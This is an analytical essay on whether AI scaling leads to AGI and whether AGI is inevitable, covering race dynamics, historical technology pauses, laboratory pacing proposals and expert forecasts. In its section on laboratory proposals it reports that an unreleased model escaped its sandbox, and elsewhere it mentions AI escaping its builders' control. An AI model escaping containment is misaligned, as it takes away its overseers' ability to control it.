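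This is a strong argument, but it doesn't justify a sharp line between mathematics and everything else. Nearly all work has results that somebody can eventually judge, such as whether a shop makes a profit or a patient recovers. Fields differ in how long judging the results takes, how much it costs and how far luck affects them. A computer can often check a formal proof within minutes, so a model can practise on thousands in a day. A business plan may take two years to succeed or fail, and may fail because of a recession. If this is right, AI should improve fastest where results are easiest to check and more slowly elsewhere, without stopping at any particular boundary.

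Practice on checkable problems can also improve judgement that nobody checks directly. A model with better hunches about which approach will work completes more proofs, so rewarding completed proofs strengthens the hunches, even though no program scores them. Nobody knows how far this improvement carries over to a negotiation or a hiring decision. Ease of checking may not fully explain where models do well. A simulator can check at once whether a humanoid robot has finished its task, yet models perform much worse there than in mathematics, perhaps because developers have put less effort into robotics.

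If mathematics is a preview, the gap between checkable and uncheckable work should narrow over the next few years as models improve, even where developers have done no special training. If it is a special case, the gap should persist or widen. Results on ARC-AGI-3 can't settle which is right, because completing a level is a clear signal of success. So far, there is better evidence for why mathematics came first than for other fields following at a similar pace. I expect evidence about those fields to come slowly, because fields where work is hard to check are also the hardest to benchmark.

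### Agent swarms and self-improvement

Some people expect the remaining gaps to close once many AI systems work together, or once AI does its own research. The argument for groups of agents relies on an analogy with people, who together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (Holme, 2026) is a friendly but critical reply to an essay in *Science*. Holme regards the coming "collective superintelligence" of agents as one of the AI industry's narratives, which he believes leading journals are too willing to promote.

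The comparison with people leaves out that groups of people benefit from knowing different things and making different mistakes. If 101 advisers each have a 60 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98 percent of the time. If the advisers are copies of one model that all make the same error, the vote is right 60 percent of the time, the same as a single copy. A proof checker largely removes this problem, since one correct attempt is enough. Swarms should therefore help most in the fields where AI is already strongest, though they may not be essential even there. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

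Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the hope that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed observes that the AI industry once aimed for general intelligence but now concentrates on programming and AI research. Automated researchers could very quickly improve models at whatever the researchers can measure, while the models' judgement, taste and ability to manage people improved much less.

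Aschenbrenner would answer that automated researchers would solve the remaining problems, including how to train models for work that is hard to measure. They might, since human researchers have already moved from training models to predict text to rewarding them for proofs, and faster research could bring more such advances. But a faster researcher still needs some way to tell whether a new method has produced better judgement. Where only experience in the world can show this, research cannot go much faster than that experience accumulates. Reed's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that every ability will accelerate together, but it gives little reason to expect the narrow acceleration in AI research to fail.

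### Two definitions, two answers

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and Greg Brockman ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Whether the model did mark the onset depends on the definition of AGI, and OpenAI has used two that give different answers.

Current models meet Altman's loose 2025 definition, which requires human-level work on increasingly complex problems in many fields. They prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove, complete long software tasks, and learn unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. Someone who uses this definition can say that the third step of the inference already holds, though much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and better harnesses, not from lower loss alone.

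OpenAI's charter sets a much higher standard by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No published result shows that any model meets it. In October EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks, and that the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not settle the question. Much valuable work is physical, and a model that fails 39 of 100 attempts with a simulated robot is not close to outperforming people at it. Leaving out physical work, as the usual definition of AGI does, makes the standard easier to meet, but a model would still need to work reliably for months in fields where nobody can check its answers automatically.

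Models also don't yet meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a person can as efficiently as a person can, even though they have nearly solved its latest test. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas. Its definition has stayed the same, though critics may call the new test moving the goalposts. ARC Prize has always presented its tests as ways to find what is still missing, so a perfect score means only that researchers have to look elsewhere for the next gap.

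## Whether AGI is inevitable if scaling works

If the inputs keep growing, lower loss keeps bringing new abilities, and those abilities add up to general intelligence, then a few companies could build AGI. But AGI is inevitable only if nobody will stop them, and that depends more on people than on scaling laws.

### What "inevitable" can mean

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, asks whether a superintelligent machine is possible and then, separately, whether humans will build one if it is. Forecasts that rely on scaling curves often answer only the first of these. "If compute keeps growing at this rate, AGI will arrive by 2035" is a conditional forecast, and someone can be confident of it while doubting that compute will keep growing. An unconditional forecast has to take that doubt into account:

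P(AGI) = P(AGI | growth) × P(growth) + P(AGI | no growth) × P(no growth)

Someone might be 90 percent sure that continued growth would bring AGI by 2035, give growth a 70 percent chance of continuing, and give AGI a 20 percent chance by that date if growth does not continue. Their overall probability of AGI by 2035 should then be 69 percent (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

AGI is inevitable in the strict sense only if no choice open to people would prevent it. Even a 99 percent forecast would not establish that, just as a heavy smoker can be almost certain to smoke tomorrow and still be able to stop. A proof of strict inevitability would have to show that AGI arrives under every policy people could adopt, including those they will probably reject.

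Whether AGI is inevitable also depends on who is trying to prevent it and for how long. One company cannot prevent AGI by stopping if its rivals carry on, though all the companies together could. A ban might hold for ten years and then fail. The most plausible claims of inevitability are therefore that no single developer or country can prevent AGI, and that a joint effort to prevent it would not last.

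### The argument from competition

Imagine a company deciding whether to slow down, with one rival facing the same decision. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4, or 2 if winning a race is dangerous | 1 |

If racing against a slower rival is worth 4, the company does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Only outside enforcement can get them both to slow down.

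A hastily built AI might escape the winner's control. If that risk makes winning such a race worth only 2, the company should slow down as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, similarly argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people are too quick to call AI an arms race, since a dangerous system would also harm the side that built it. In that case, companies may need only a reliable way to check on each other. But trust gets harder with more rivals. A company facing one rival that is 80 percent likely to slow down should slow down too. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them slow down is only 41 percent, so the company should race.

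The leading developers are close enough together for a short delay to matter. When Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Aschenbrenner made the corresponding argument about states in "The Free World Must Prevail", a later chapter of his essay. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so that a lead of a year or two, or even months, could settle a conflict. He thought China could catch up by building power plants faster than the US and stealing American algorithms. He considered a treaty fanciful, because any government that feared AGI would also see what it stood to lose by coming second. A country that broke the treaty could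 pull ahead before the others responded.

The spread of methods and falling compute requirements strengthen the argument. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that one Chinese company had joined the three to five in the US that could build models at or near the frontier. Epoch AI's index suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth of its previous level each year. If that continued for five years, matching a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^23, less than GPT-3 took. Many universities and small companies could then do it. The rate would probably fall if the largest developers stopped experimenting, since much of the progress comes from their research and some algorithms save compute only in large runs. But published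 methods would remain available.

The strongest case for inevitability over a long period is that restraint has to succeed every year, while somebody has to build AGI only once. An agreement with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 64 percent chance of collapsing within fifty years. This doesn't prove that AGI is inevitable, because an agreement may become more stable as institutions develop to support it. The argument also suggests that delay is easier to achieve than permanent prevention, and a delay of decades could change what people build and how safely they build it.

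### Investment that people can withhold

The kind of scaling that has worked so far is very hard to do by accident or in secret. The largest cloud companies expect to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Investors can refuse to fund it, local authorities can refuse permits, and electricity companies can refuse a connection. Other industries have stopped pursuing measures of performance when doing so was no longer profitable, as chip makers did with clock speed and airlines with cruising speed.

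Governments have another means of control, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. The US has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, so it already uses policy to influence who can scale and how fast. These controls are in some tension with the view that competition makes AI ungovernable, since they can be worth having only if governments can affect the pace of AI in at least one country. Amodei argues that rivalry with authoritarian states rules out stopping, but he also wrote in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (quoted in ChinaTalk) that DeepSeek's releases made export controls even more important.

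Control over chips works best against the projects that need the most chips. A legal limit of 10^26 operations on single training runs would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models. To slow the company down, a government would have to limit its total compute, including what it uses for experiments. That is possible while the compute is in a few enormous buildings, but it will no longer work if AGI eventually takes only a modest cluster. Visible investment is therefore a good reason to think people could delay AGI now, but a weaker reason to think they could prevent it permanently.

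### Two technologies that people held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer-causing genes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, and by 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

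As in AI, the researchers raised the alarm themselves, wanted time rather than a permanent ban, and competed fiercely for discoveries. They paused anyway. But their field was small and relied on public grants, which a government agency could withhold. Waiting might have lost a laboratory a prize, but it could leave an AI company unable to pay for its data centres. The pause also lasted less than a year and covered only some experiments. It is good evidence that competitors can agree to a short delay, but it doesn't show that they could give up a technology.

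The US abandoned biological weapons during the Cold War, even though it was competing with rival states. President Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969, and the US destroyed its stockpile. A treaty that opened for signature in 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and more than 180 countries have joined it.

The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it, employing tens of thousands of people. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992. Aschenbrenner's supporters can fairly cite this as an example of what happens when one side trusts a treaty, but their opponents can point out that the US stuck to its decision for decades and did not lose the Cold War as a result.

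The ban on biological weapons is an imperfect guide to whether countries would limit AI. The US gave up little when it renounced biological weapons, because they are hard to aim and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. AI earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year and may help to cure diseases, so countries would have stronger reasons not to sign an agreement to limit large-scale training. But such an agreement would be easier to verify than the treaty on biological weapons, because inspectors would find a gigawatt data centre much more easily than a laboratory that grows anthrax.

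### Technological determinism and self-fulfilling forecasts

Scholars have long debated whether technology develops along a set course. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that it advances in a roughly fixed order because each step needs the ones before it. As evidence, he cited the many cases in which several people independently made the same discovery at about the same time. Applied to AI, his argument suggests that once powerful chips, the web and transformers existed, somebody would have discovered that larger models work better. If OpenAI had not trained GPT-3, another company probably would have trained something similar.

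Heilbroner's argument, though, is about the order of inventions, not how far or how fast people will take any one of them. The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a middle position called technological momentum. A young technology is easy to redirect, but it becomes harder to change as it gathers investment, jobs and trained specialists. AI has a lot of momentum. Anthropic alone has about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and it would have trouble paying for them if it stopped improving its models. But Hughes did not think momentum was irresistible.

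Nuclear missiles became more accurate decade after decade. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that this depended on military organisations that wanted accuracy and kept paying for it, even though it looked like natural technical progress. Airlines used related navigation equipment, but once it was accurate enough to fly by, they mostly wanted it to be cheap and reliable. MacKenzie also argued that steady technological trends can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect a trend to continue invest and plan accordingly, and their efforts keep it going. Chip makers did this with Moore's law when they drew up shared schedules for the next generations of chips.

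Forecasts of AGI could help bring it about. Investors who believe that scaling leads to AGI pay for larger clusters, and a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too. The rival can then cite that government's programme to justify its own. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, which they call reflexivity, among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

Expectations can explain why companies built the clusters, but not why loss fell when they trained models on them. No amount of confidence would have made a perpetual-motion machine work. A forecast can also make its own outcome less likely. The prediction that AI will soon improve itself has frightened some developers into asking for limits. So even if belief in a race helped to cause it, the race may still be real and hard to leave. But if shared expectations are part of the cause, people can influence the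 race, and changing those expectations is one way to slow it down.

### What the laboratories propose

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now describe the pace of AI as something people choose. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

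When others called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, not halting progress.

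*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei argues that AI development does not carry a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of developers and societies. Yet he calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So by his account, one company could stop, but getting everyone to stop is infeasible.

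Anthropic has taken some small steps alone. Lotz reports that the six-week delay was meant to give the company time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models.

OpenAI has slowed down too. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). These pauses are evidence against the view that competition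 dictates every company's pace. But they lasted weeks or months, and a company that can pause for six weeks may be unable to pause for two years.

In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki asked developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He acknowledged that publishing the losses of OpenAI's models would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

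Eight days later, Altman and Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that people must make "deliberate choices" about the world they want, and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and that they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They said OpenAI's own pause, which they dated to September, had come "at a real competitive cost".

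These proposals make sense only if an agreement can slow AI's progress, so anyone who makes them cannot also hold that scaling laws fix its pace. But the proposals do little to answer the argument from competition. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not say where a limit should sit or when it should start either. Companies cannot tell whether their rivals have complied with a limit that has no number, so they have no reason to become more confident in them. And if crossing the limit carries no penalty, a company that gains by racing still gains. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal "a fancy (though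 thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if the proposal is an opening offer, as several OpenAI employees described Pachocki's version, but it fairly describes what binds OpenAI today.

Choosing a number for the limit would raise further problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Developers can correct for this by measuring loss per character. Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning is more serious. Ivanov estimates from open models that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result also holds for the leading closed models.

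In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that developers would keep finding better algorithms while they waited at a limit, and that the pause might end suddenly if China stole those algorithms. He would rather cap companies' compute, which slows research as well as training. Inspectors could also verify a compute cap more easily, since counting chips is simpler than assessing models' abilities. A government, and probably several, would still have to enforce the cap.

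None of the companies proposes to give up the goal. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards and also listed an automated AI researcher among the things the company intends to build. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable could accept all of these proposals and expect AGI a few years later.

### Current forecasts

Some laboratories have said they are almost certain about dates. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that AI would have the abilities of a new country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030", and possibly by 2026 or 2027. Others who expect AGI are more cautious. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He means an agent that can do the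 cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories.

The largest recent panel gave much later dates for AGI, using a more demanding definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost.

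| Forecaster | Standard | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Cognitive tasks that most people can do | 50% by 2028 |
| Experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | Same as for experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

The dates of 2050 and 2047 assume that AGI arrives this century. An expert who held the median views would give AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2100 and half that, 40 percent, by 2050. If AGI does arrive by 2100, the experts give it a 25 percent chance of arriving before 2039 and a 75 percent chance before 2065. Without that condition, the chances are about 20 and 60 percent. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, so the dates include any delay in persuading them.

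Different definitions explain only some of the gap. Legg has said that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, so minimal AGI in 2028 would mean full AGI between 2031 and 2034. That is well before the panel's medians, although matching the greatest scientists and composers seems at least as hard as outperforming good professionals. Question wording also affects the answers a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers in one 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

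The panel's dates are probably somewhat late. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80 percent chance of completing software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but eighteen months of results are weaker evidence about when AI will meet a standard that covers every office job.

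Even if all these forecasters agreed, their forecasts would not show whether AGI is inevitable. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how forecasts differ under different policies. METR (2025) tried a related method with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters for predictions conditional on several hypothetical developments in AI.

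Forecasters could use the same method to test inevitability directly, by estimating the chance of AGI by 2050 with and without a compute limit enforced by the US and China. Estimates of 10 percent with the limit and 80 percent without it would mean that AGI was likely but avoidable. If the estimates were 75 and 80 percent, even a successful agreement would hardly reduce the chance of AGI.
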